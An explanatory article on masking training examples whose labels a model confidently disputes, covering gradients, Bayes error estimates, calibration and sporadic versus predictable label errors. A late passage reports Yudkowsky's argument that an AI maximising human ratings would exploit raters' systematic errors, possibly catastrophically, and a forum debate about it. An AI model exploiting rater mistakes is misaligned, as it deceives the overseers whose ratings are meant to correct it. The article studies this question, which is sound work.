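# Leaving out training examples whose labels the model confidently disputes: sporadic and predictable label errors

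## What label errors do to training, and what a gradient mask does

A label error is a training label that differs from the answer the task defines as correct. MIT's lecture *Label Errors* (2024) gives the examples of a dog photo labelled "fox" and a tweet that welcomes someone to a team but is labelled toxic. The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. A model that fits wrong labels makes worse predictions.

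Partway through training, a model sometimes gives a label almost no probability and puts nearly all of it on another answer. This *confident disagreement* can be a sign that the label is wrong. One response is to apply a *gradient mask*, which multiplies the example's loss by zero so that the example does not change the model in that step. The mask works best on isolated errors that similar examples contradict. It can do harm when the same mistake recurs throughout the data, or when the label is right and the model has not yet learned the case.

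### From a prediction to a gradient

A classifier assigns each input to one of $K$ classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for every class, called a logit, and then converting the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Language models use the same function, and their classes are the tokens in a vocabulary (words and pieces of words).

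How badly a prediction fits the label $y$ is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the label. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and 2.30 if it is "dog". The loss grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

The training program then computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses the sum of the gradients from a batch of examples. An example changes the model only through its gradient, so multiplying its loss by zero prevents it from changing the model.

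What does this gradient look like at the logits? Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

$$L = \log \sum_j \exp(z_j) - z_y$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The derivative of the second is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. Writing $e_y$ for the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in the position of the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is

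$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y$$

With the label "chicken", the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A gradient descent step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities.

This vector has a maximum length. Its squared length is $(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2$. The probabilities in the sum add up to $1-p_y$, and the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. Therefore

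$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y) \le \sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$$

*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on protecting training data from reconstruction, relies on the same limit. A prediction comes close to this limit only when the model confidently disputes the label, giving almost no probability to the label and almost all of it to a single other class. However, the limit applies to the gradient at the logits. The gradient for the weights is $p - e_y$ multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and these derivatives can be large.

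Here are three cases with ten classes. Any probability that the description leaves over is divided equally among the remaining classes. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out the whole prediction is, from 0 for complete certainty to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten equal probabilities.

| Case | Probability on label | Largest other probability | Loss | Entropy | Length of $p - e_y$ |
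|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.949 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.001 | 0.99 | 6.91 | 0.08 | 1.406 |

When the model goes from being uncertain about a label to confidently disputing it, the loss triples but the gradient grows by only about half. A single wrong label therefore does limited damage at the logits in any one step. But the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink as the model learns them, while the gradient from a wrong label stays near its maximum until the model memorises that label. Suppose a batch of 100 has 95 examples in the first row of the table and 5 label errors in the last. The gradient lengths add up to 5.0 for the 95 examples and 7.0 for the 5 errors, so 5% of the labels supply more than half of the total.

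Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, as *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) points out, so their lengths alone don't determine their combined effect. The gradients from sporadic label errors tend to cancel, but those from an error that recurs on similar inputs push the model in the same direction every time.

### The masking rule

For example $i$ with label $y_i$, the mask $m_i$ and the masked loss over $n$ examples are

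$$m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p_{i,y_i} < \tau \ \text{ and } \ H(p_i) < \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \left(-\log p_{i,y_i}\right)$$

The first condition, low probability on the label, keeps the rule from masking examples where the model confidently agrees with the label. The second condition, low entropy, requires the model to be confident in a different label. Without it, the rule would also mask inputs the model has not learned. In a task with a thousand classes, for example, an untrained model gives every label a probability of about 0.001. With the illustrative values $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, only the last row of the table meets both conditions.

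In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a mask of this form on language-model training data, masking tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% on both measures. They wanted to stop the model from losing general abilities, and the tokens they masked were not necessarily wrong. They argued for the second condition because a low probability alone can mean either that the model still has something to learn or that the token conflicts with a firm prediction. This reasoning also applies to label errors.

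*LiNC* (2026) describes a related test without fixed thresholds. The method learns a trust weight for every label. Training raises the weight when the surprise at the label, $-\log p_y$, is below the entropy of the prediction, and lowers it when the surprise is above the entropy. In the table, trust rises for agreement (surprise 0.05, entropy 0.31), stays the same for uncertainty, where the two are equal, and falls for confident disagreement (surprise 6.91, entropy 0.08).

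*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) followed images of skin lesions through training and found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images but stayed high for mislabelled ones. A rule that requires low entropy would therefore miss many of those errors. Requiring high entropy instead would not solve the problem, because a mole wrongly labelled as melanoma and a difficult mole with the right label had almost the same entropy curve.

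Suitable thresholds also depend on the noise rate. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of labels among similar inputs, including the wrong labels. Suppose 1% of labels in a ten-class task are wrong at random. A model that has learned the frequencies exactly assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right class and 0.0011 to each wrong one, with an entropy of 0.08, and the illustrative rule catches the errors. At a noise rate of 10%, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.011, the entropy rises to 0.54, and the rule catches nothing. Real networks can be more or less certain than this ideal, but a threshold copied from a cleaner data set may not work.

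### Sporadic and predictable errors

A shopper who writes a glowing review of a kettle but clicks one star instead of five has made a *sporadic error*. Nothing in the text predicts the mistake, and most glowing reviews have the right rating. Annotators who don't know wild boars and label them "pig" make a *predictable error*, which the literature often calls systematic. The features that make the animal a boar also cause the wrong label, so similar photographs tend to have the same mistake. Both the misplaced click and the boars appear in MIT's lecture, which notes that no one labelled missiles or keyboards as pigs.

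Researchers usually classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out three models, with $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true class and $\tilde{y}$ for the recorded label:

- Symmetric noise replaces a label with probability $\rho$ and picks every wrong class equally often: $P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i) = \rho/(K-1)$ for $j \neq i$.
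- Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each pair of classes, $P(\tilde{y}=j \mid x, y=i) = T_{ij}$, and ignores everything else about the input.
- Instance-dependent noise, $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, can vary from one input to the next. A dog in a low-contrast photograph looks like a black cat, and a handwritten 4 whose open top has filled in looks like a 9.

These noise models do not correspond exactly to the distinction between sporadic and predictable errors. Symmetric noise at moderate rates produces sporadic errors. Class-conditional noise can produce either kind, depending on its rate. If 5% of boars are labelled "pig", most boars still have the correct label, but if 60% are, the wrong label is the usual one. Predictable errors arise mostly from instance-dependent noise, but this noise can also produce sporadic errors, since a blurred photograph with a one-in-five chance of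 a wrong label still has mostly well-labelled neighbours. The effect of a mask depends on which label is most common among similar inputs.

In the extreme case where 99 of every 100 boars are labelled "pig", a model that fits the data gives "pig" nearly all the probability on every boar. It then confidently disputes the few correct labels, so the mask removes those examples and leaves the errors in place.

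Experiments confirm that the noise rate alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), noise between paired classes is harder to handle than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are plausible. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that several established training methods perform worse on human errors than on synthetic ones at the same rate. Islam and colleagues had a pool of classifiers label degraded images. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on the resulting noise in ways that they did not at comparable levels of noise from imperfect raters. None of these experiments tests the mask itself, but they do mean that a good result under symmetric noise is weak evidence of how well a method will work on data that people labelled.

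### Filters of the 1990s

Researchers used classifiers to check training labels before deep learning. Brodley and Friedl presented one such filter in *Identifying and Eliminating Mislabeled Training Instances* (1996) and tested it more fully in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They split the training data into four parts, trained three different kinds of classifier on three of the parts and had them classify the fourth, then repeated this until every example had been classified. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, while a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. The final model trains on the remaining examples. Unlike a mask that relies on the model in training, the filter never checks a label with a classifier that has trained on it.

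Brodley and Friedl took satellite data for mapping land cover and randomly swapped labels between classes that experts thought easy to confuse. In one setting, with 14.2% of the labels corrupted, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate without filtering, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter, compared with 87.3% with no added noise. The consensus filter discarded 7% of the good examples and kept 42% of the corrupted ones, while the majority filter discarded 20% of the good and kept 18% of the corrupted. Here, keeping bad labels hurt accuracy more than losing good examples did, even though about 540 of the 895 examples that the majority filter discarded had uncorrupted labels. Brodley and Friedl recommended the consensus filter when data are scarce.

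Another of their data sets, which graded days in an Australian bush region from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire), shows the danger of filtering more clearly than the averages do. Before any noise was added, the filters tagged almost all the fire days as mislabelled; the majority filter kept about 24 of the 373 days in the mildest fire grade. Yet a decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. Roughly 70% of the days had no fire, so a model that never predicted a fire would have scored about as well.

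They also saw that if one mechanism labelled all the data, its systematic errors appear in the test set as well as the training set, so high test accuracy may only show that the classifier has learned them. Their filter assumes that label errors are independent of the classifiers used to find them, and they injected errors at random in their experiments. The gains are therefore evidence about sporadic errors and do not carry over to predictable ones.

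Even when label errors are sporadic, a correctly labeled exception can look just like a mistake. Guyon, Matic and Vapnik (1996) wrote in *Discovering Informative Patterns and Data Cleaning* that a surprising example is either informative or garbage, and their solution was to show such examples to a human expert. The worry goes back at least to 1777, when Daniel Bernoulli feared that a rejected astronomical observation might be the one that would have best corrected the others.

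A large gradient can come from a useful example or from a wrong label. Paul and colleagues scored the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by the length of $p - e_y$ early in training, averaged over ten runs. Training on the higher-scoring half matched the accuracy of training on everything. They then trained on a sliding window of 40% of the images, moving from low scores to high. Accuracy improved as the window moved up, until it included the very highest scores. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they randomised 10% of the labels. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) uses the same length, rescaled within each class, to find wrong labels. The same quantity is therefore used to choose both which examples to keep and which labels to discard. A *hard correct example*, one whose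 label is right but which the model gets wrong, can meet both conditions of the masking rule as easily as a label error can, and masking it withholds a correction the model needs.

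## How strongly a confident disagreement points to a wrong label

A confident disagreement can come from a label error or from a correctly labeled but hard example. Which is more likely depends on both the noise rate and the model's prediction, and Bayes' rule combines the two.

### The probability that a label is wrong

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the true class of an input is $k$, and let $T_{ky}$ be the rate at which annotators give class $k$ the label $y$. An example can end up with the label $y$ in two ways. Either its true class is $y$ and the annotator labelled it correctly, which has probability $p_y T_{yy}$, or its true class is some other $k$ and the annotator chose $y$ by mistake, which has probability $p_k T_{ky}$ for each such class. The probability $r$ that the label is wrong is the mistakes' share of the total:

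$$r = \frac{\sum_{k\neq y} p_k T_{ky}}{\sum_{k \neq y} p_k T_{ky} + p_y T_{yy}}$$

This assumes class-conditional noise. If the noise is instance-dependent, $T_{ky}$ should be the rate for inputs like the one in question.

Under symmetric noise at rate $\rho$, every $T_{ky}$ with $k \neq y$ equals $\rho/(K-1)$, and $T_{yy}$ equals $1-\rho$. The odds that the label is wrong are then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{1-p_y}{p_y} \cdot \frac{\rho}{(K-1)(1-\rho)}$$

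The first factor is the model's odds against the label. The second is small because any particular mistake is rare. With ten classes and a 5% error rate, the second factor is 0.0056/0.95, or about 0.0058. The label is therefore more likely wrong than right only when the model's odds against it exceed about 171 to 1, which means $p_y$ is below about 0.006.

| Probability on label | 10 classes, 5% errors | 10 classes, 0.5% errors | 1,000 classes, 5% errors |
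|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| 0.00001 | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |

A label with a probability of 0.001 is probably wrong in the first column but probably correct in the second. When the noise rate is ten times lower, the label probability must also be about ten times lower for an error to be equally likely.

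If a data set has no label errors, every flag is false. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that after two passes through clean data, a network's top prediction differed from the label 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.8% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Someone who treated those disagreements as errors would discard nearly a tenth of CIFAR-100, even though the labels were correct.

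A rough estimate of the noise rate is usually good enough. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels by hand estimates a 5% rate to within about two percentage points. If the true rate is between 3% and 7%, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001 in a ten-class task still has a 77% to 89% chance of being wrong.

### Many classes and unsure models

An untrained model with 1,000 classes gives the label a probability of 0.001. The error probability in the last column of the table is then 5%, which is the same as the noise rate, so the prediction adds no information. If a model gives 0.99 to a different class and divides the rest evenly, the label gets about 0.00001, and the error probability rises to 84%. A threshold that works for ten classes is therefore far too loose for 1,000.

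The formula for symmetric noise depends only on $p_y$, not on entropy. Entropy matters when annotators confuse particular classes. Suppose that in a task with 1,000 classes they label 5% of huskies as malamutes, label 95% of malamutes correctly and never label anything else as a malamute. A photograph is labeled "malamute", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.001. If the model gives "husky" 0.99, the label is wrong with probability 98%. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, the label is wrong with probability 5%. If it gives "teapot" 0.99 and "husky" almost nothing, the label is very probably right, because nobody labels teapots as malamutes and the photograph may show a teapot in front of the dog.

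Low entropy in the model's prediction is useful evidence of a wrong label, but the class the model prefers also matters. If annotators often confuse that class with the labeled one, the disagreement is much stronger evidence of an error than an equally confident disagreement between classes they never confuse.

The calculation is simpler with only two classes, because a low probability on the label always means high confidence in the alternative. Under symmetric noise, the label is equally likely to be right or wrong when $p_y$ equals the noise rate. If 10% of labels are wrong, the model has to be more than 90% sure of the other class before the label is more likely wrong than right.

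### Calibration

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when a model gives a class a probability of 0.001, that class should be the true one about once in a thousand cases. Suppose the model is overconfident and the class is really the true one once in a hundred cases. With ten classes and 5% errors, the formula would then give an 85% chance that the label is wrong, when the real chance is 37%. A filter that relied on the model's probabilities would throw out more correct labels than wrong ones in these cases.

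An error of that size in a small probability can accompany a much smaller error in the large one. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibration, divides all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. If a ten-class prediction puts 0.99 on one class and 0.001 on the label, and the right constant is 1.5, the top probability drops to 0.91. The label's probability rises ninefold, to 0.009, and the probability that the label is wrong falls from 85% to 39%.

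Miscalibration can be severe. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and its accuracy. For a leading classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap on held-out images was 0.262 before temperature scaling and 0.030 after. For a small Llama language model on multiple-choice exam questions, a similar correction reduced the gap only from 0.183 to 0.090.

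Even the best of these results gives little assurance that the small probabilities the filter relies on are accurate. An average gap of 0.03 is thirty times a label probability of 0.001, and the measure covers only the top answer. Checking the small probabilities directly takes a lot of verified data. If a practitioner examines 3,000 independent cases in which the model gave a class a probability of 0.001, and the class is never the true one, the 95% upper limit on its real frequency is still about 0.001.

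There is another trap. The formula needs the probability of the *true class*, whereas a model trained on noisy labels learns the probability of the *recorded label*, which is

$$q_y = p_y T_{yy} + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k T_{ky}$$

With ten classes and 5% symmetric noise, $q_y$ never falls below 0.0056, even for a label that is certainly wrong. A true-class probability of 0.001 corresponds to a $q_y$ of 0.0065. Anyone who puts 0.0065 into the formula as though it were $p_y$ gets an error probability of 47% instead of 85%. Under symmetric noise one can convert back:

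$$p_y = \frac{q_y - \rho/(K-1)}{1-\rho-\rho/(K-1)}$$

But this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either can ruin the answer. It is safer to calibrate on a small set of examples whose labels experts have verified. Calibrating on additional noisy labels doesn't help, since it makes the model better at predicting the recorded label. Hao and colleagues calibrated on ImageNet's own validation labels, about 12% of which are incorrect according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

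### The cost of each mistake

How high should the error probability be before one masks an example? Let $a$ be the harm from training on a wrong label and $b$ the loss from leaving out a correct one, measured in the same units. Masking avoids an expected harm of $ra$ and incurs an expected loss of $(1-r)b$. It pays when

$$r > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. It drops to 20% if the wrong label does four times as much harm as the correct one does good, and rises to 80% if the correct label does four times as much good as the wrong one does harm. With ten classes and 5% symmetric noise, the 50%, 20% and 80% thresholds mean masking when $p_y$ is below 0.006, 0.023 and 0.0015 respectively.

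Experiments give only indirect evidence about $a$ and $b$. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples did not. Losing the correct labels among those random examples evidently did little harm. However, the correct examples that a filter removes are hard, and some may help training far more than the average example does.

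The harm from losing an example also depends on the size of its class. Losing one of 5,000 photographs of cats hardly matters, but losing one of 20 photographs of a rare species might. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before masking an example from a small class. Brodley and Friedl preferred their more cautious filter for the same reason when data were scarce.

### How often people confirm the error

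The formula gives the expected precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Several groups have had people check flagged labels.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave four language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, four prompts each and averaged their probabilities. They took 160 examples from each of four data sets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. The models had not been fine-tuned on these labels. Two of the researchers judged the examples on which the models' averaged prediction contradicted the label, without seeing the prediction or the label.

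Based on the published percentages, the ensemble disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels, and 84 of those labels (46%) were wrong. Precision was lowest, at 28%, on a paraphrasing data set where 6% of the sampled labels were wrong, and highest, at 62%, on a dialogue data set where 21% were. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were errors. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 74% for two classes, a noise rate of 13% and a label probability of 0.05. But the labels were hard to judge, and the two experts agreed on 76% of the examples at first and 93% after discussing them.

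Nahum and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other examples from the same data sets, at most 840 from each, after removing those the ensemble disputed. The results improved as they raised the confidence threshold, and at high thresholds the filtered data beat the full data. Removing random examples produced no such gain. The cost rule predicts that a higher threshold will help when training data is this scarce, because a low one discards too many correct labels.

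Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to classify the sentiment of reviews, then ranked 25,000 test reviews from IMDB and 25,000 from Amazon by loss. Five crowd workers read each of the top reviews, and a label counted as an error unless at least three of them agreed with it. By this standard, 909 of the top 1,310 IMDB labels (69%) and 660 of the top 1,000 Amazon labels (66%) were wrong. Errors were more common at the very top of the ranking, where 276 of 316 IMDB labels (87%) and 291 of 381 Amazon labels (76%) were wrong.

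These figures depend heavily on what counts as an error. At least three workers agreed on a replacement label for only 328 of the 909 IMDB errors. Many of the others were presumably mixed reviews with no clear sentiment. Counting only the errors with an agreed replacement lowers precision to 25% on IMDB and 52% on Amazon. The formula assumes that each input has a single true class, which may not hold even when the model is confident. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compares the entropy of models' predictions with the spread of human answers about pairs of sentences. For a family of small models, the correlation was 0.39 on one data set and about zero on another.

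The measured share of errors also depends on who checks the labels. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier crowd check of flagged reviews with workers they had screened for quality. For the same reviews, the share judged to be errors fell from 55% to 41% on IMDB and from 73% to 51% on Amazon. Even the screened workers matched the experts' verdicts on only 72 of 100 reviews. Checkers' mistakes alone could easily put a reported precision off by ten points.

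Chong and colleagues also found that real errors are harder to spot than artificial ones. In IMDB, the distance between the losses on wrong labels and the losses on clean ones was 5.04 for labels swapped at random but 2.67 for errors that workers had confirmed. A threshold tuned on injected errors will therefore probably miss many real ones.

For images, the best evidence comes from ImageNet's validation set, because Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 images from scratch. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used their work to check how often a label is wrong when classifiers reject it. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images where a single standard network disagreed with the label, and 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers did. Taking the same number of images with the lowest average probability on the label gave 58%, so requiring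 all the classifiers to disagree had little advantage over averaging their probabilities.

Judging by Guo's figures, the unanimous disagreements, though more precise, contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, while the single network's disagreements contained roughly 60%. Most of the false flags were pictures of several objects, one of which matched the label. Only 11% of the images whose labels all 66 classifiers disputed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Some of the pictures with several objects might still be worth masking when training a model that has to choose one label per image.

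Guo's results on CIFAR-10 show that a filter can do well even when errors are rare. Only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human answer, yet about half of the labels that the strictest groups of classifiers rejected were wrong. These classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled image, so there were few false flags to outnumber the real errors. But these groups rejected very few labels. One rejected 13, of which 7 were wrong.

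Hao and colleagues flagged an ImageNet label when two strong classifiers both disagreed with it, and had annotators examine 1,000 of the flagged images. They compared their method with confident learning, a widely used method that flags labels using predictions from models that did not train on them. Of the labels that only their method flagged, 66.5% were errors, versus 53.7% of those that only confident learning flagged. Precision fell steadily as they included less confident disagreements. The 66.5% is probably an overestimate, because the annotators could see the models' answers and the categories of error included images with several objects.

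The least encouraging result comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) spent about two years reviewing every label with a team of student annotators. They then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents, using eleven models. Depending on the model, between 40% and 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, and the flags covered only 11% to 23% of all such labels. The most accurate model had the highest precision but found the fewest errors.

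Precision also varied by category. It was 69% for letters, where 31% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, and 37% for specifications, where only 3% were. The base rate of errors does not fully explain the variation, since scientific reports had a 13% error rate but a precision of just 32%. Larson and Leach attribute the missed errors to category boundaries that nobody had defined. Annotators had repeatedly filed memos as letters, and the models had learned to do the same.

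## Telling sporadic errors from predictable ones before filtering

The models missed many of the memos labeled as letters in RVL-CDIP because they had learned the annotators' habit of labeling memos that way. A gradient mask has the same weakness, because it removes the minority label among similar inputs whether or not that label is correct.

### One set of numbers, two explanations

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 inputs so alike that a model makes the same prediction for all of them, and annotators labelled 950 of them A and 50 of them B. A model that has learned these frequencies gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05, with an entropy of 0.20. The illustrative thresholds from earlier (0.01 for the label's probability and 0.1 for the entropy) would mask none of these examples, but thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 would mask the 50 labelled B.

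In a group with 950 examples labeled A and 50 labeled B, the mask removes the 50 Bs. If A is correct, the Bs are slips and the mask removes every error in the group. If B is correct and most annotators share a mistake, the mask removes the only correct labels and leaves 950 errors in place.

The rule works from the same numbers in both cases. In the notation used above for noisy labels, the probability of a recorded B is

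$$q_B = p_A T_{AB} + p_B T_{BB}$$

In the first case the true class is A, so $p_A = 1$, and annotators write B by mistake 5% of the time, so $T_{AB} = 0.05$. In the second case the true class is B, so $p_B = 1$, and annotators recognise it only 5% of the time, so $T_{BB} = 0.05$. In both cases $q_B = 0.05$. A model trained on the recorded labels can only learn $q$, so neither its loss nor its entropy can distinguish the two cases. A bigger model or more labels from the same annotators would only estimate $q$ more precisely.

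Masking also reinforces itself. The gradient at the logits, averaged over the group, is the predicted probabilities minus the label shares, so it is zero when the prediction is (0.95, 0.05). Once the B labels are masked, it is zero only when A has a probability of 1. The probability of B therefore keeps falling, and the 50 B labels meet the conditions for masking by a wider margin with every pass through the data.

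The model's top answer is A with or without the mask. If A is correct, the mask keeps the model from memorising 50 wrong labels and makes it more certain of the right answer. If A is wrong, the model is wrong either way, but the mask removes the 5% probability it would have given to B, a clue that an auditor could have followed up.

Now suppose the split is 700 to 300. The model gives B a probability of 0.3, the entropy is 0.61, and the rule masks nothing, whichever label is correct. If A is correct, the 300 B labels are errors, and they stay in the training data. Thresholds loose enough to catch them would also mask the minority label wherever 30% of annotators disagree with the majority for a good reason.

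### How common a wrong label can become

The classic evidence that neural networks tolerate wrong labels dates from 2017. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled image in three data sets and added copies of the images with random labels. They tested the trained networks on clean labels. Some random labels are right by chance, so the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is lower than the ratio of random labels to clean ones:

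| Data set | Random labels per clean label | Wrong labels per correct label | Correct label compared with each wrong one | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.2 | 1.1 times as common | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 times as common | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 5.0 | 200 times as common | 70% (right class among top five) |

On MNIST, 11 labels in 101 were correct, but the other 90 were spread over nine wrong digits, so the right digit was still the most common label. With ten classes, if wrong labels outnumber correct ones by nine to one or more, at least one wrong label must be as common as the right one.

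In a second experiment on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 random labels per clean one and made one wrong digit increasingly common. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the right one. It then fell sharply to roughly 50%, as expected from a coin toss between the two labels.

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, explain such results by comparing a network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the most common label among the $K$ training inputs most similar to it. They found that a network's predicted probabilities roughly match the proportions of labels among these neighbours, so its top answer is wrong only if a wrong label is the most common one nearby. When they swapped each class's labels with those of a single partner class, networks stayed accurate until the noise rate approached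 50%, after which they learned the wrong label. When they spread the errors over all classes, networks stayed accurate until the rate approached 90%.

The comparison also explains why more data helps against sporadic errors. Suppose there are two classes and each neighbour's label is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The majority label is right 92% of the time with 11 neighbours and more than 99.99% of the time with 101. Rolnick and colleagues similarly found that the amount of data mattered on MNIST, where a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy if each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 if each came with 50.

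More data doesn't help if an example's neighbours all have the same wrong label. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat. To imitate this, they divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of MNIST's labels wrong, accuracy was close to 100% when the errors were scattered and about 80% when they were concentrated. The network got the test images near the mislabelled clusters wrong and the rest right. Leaving out disputed examples would not have helped with these clusters, because the model has no reason to dispute their labels.

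Human labels contain both kinds of error. The data set CIFAR-10N pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from crowd workers, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compares filtering on these labels with filtering on random errors. Before filtering, a vision transformer was about 91% accurate whether it was trained on one set of the human labels or on labels with random errors (20% symmetric noise). Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy to 95.6% with the human labels and 98.1% with the random errors. Filtering therefore helps with human labels on these photographs, but less than a test with random errors would suggest.

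Plausible mistakes also matter when a language model learns from examples in its prompt rather than through training. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), giving 10% of the examples the label of a similar category lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. When 30% had such labels, the examples no longer gave a detectable benefit over showing none.

### The dispute over predictable rater errors

The MNIST results became evidence in an argument about AI safety. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claims that "Human raters make systematic errors - regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes. An AI that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them would therefore seek out situations that people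 rate too highly, and he thinks that a powerful enough AI of this kind would kill everyone.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, an optimistic character raises Rolnick and colleagues' results as an objection. She asks why biased ratings would cause death rather than a small loss of performance, if a network can learn digits from twenty noisy labels for every clean one.

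In the discussion that followed, a defender of Yudkowsky's claim pointed out that the correct label had always been the most probable one in these experiments, except at the end of the range, where it tied with a wrong label and accuracy fell sharply. The defender argued that the results, within their limits, supported Yudkowsky, and that a network will learn the wrong answer when raters choose it more often than any other. The defender added that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

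A critic answered that raters who often give the same wrong label, though less than half the time, are also making a regular error that can be described compactly. If such errors were as dangerous as Yudkowsky says, accuracy should fall noticeably as they become more frequent, and it doesn't. The critic argued that a network will unavoidably output "7" for ones when most of them are labeled "7", and that this proves nothing about the larger claim. The critic also cited experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels kept improving with size.

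The defender replied that the test counts only the top answer. If 20% of ones are labeled "7", a well-trained model should give "7" a probability of about 20%, which doesn't affect the test result as long as "1" gets a higher probability. The error would show up in a system that draws its answers at random from the predicted probabilities. One objection to this was that accuracy in the paper falls well before the two labels tie. A shortage of data could explain that, since Rolnick and colleagues got similar accuracy at different noise levels once they had enough clean labels.

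The experiments show that a predictable error has little effect on a model's top answer while it remains a minority among similar inputs, and that the model learns the error once it is the majority. They don't show how often human raters are mostly wrong about some kind of input. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the class but not on the image, so they never tested an error confined to a particular kind of image. The clusters in Drory and colleagues' work are closer to what Yudkowsky describes. Only 20% of all labels were wrong, but every label in the affected clusters was wrong, and the network learned the mistake. Neither paper addresses whether learned errors would lead to catastrophe.

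### Wrong labels that a model learns early

Many methods for noisy data assume that networks learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. Small-loss selection, for example, trains only on the examples whose labels currently have the highest probability. Other methods keep the examples that the model learned earliest, but both approaches keep some examples with wrong labels.

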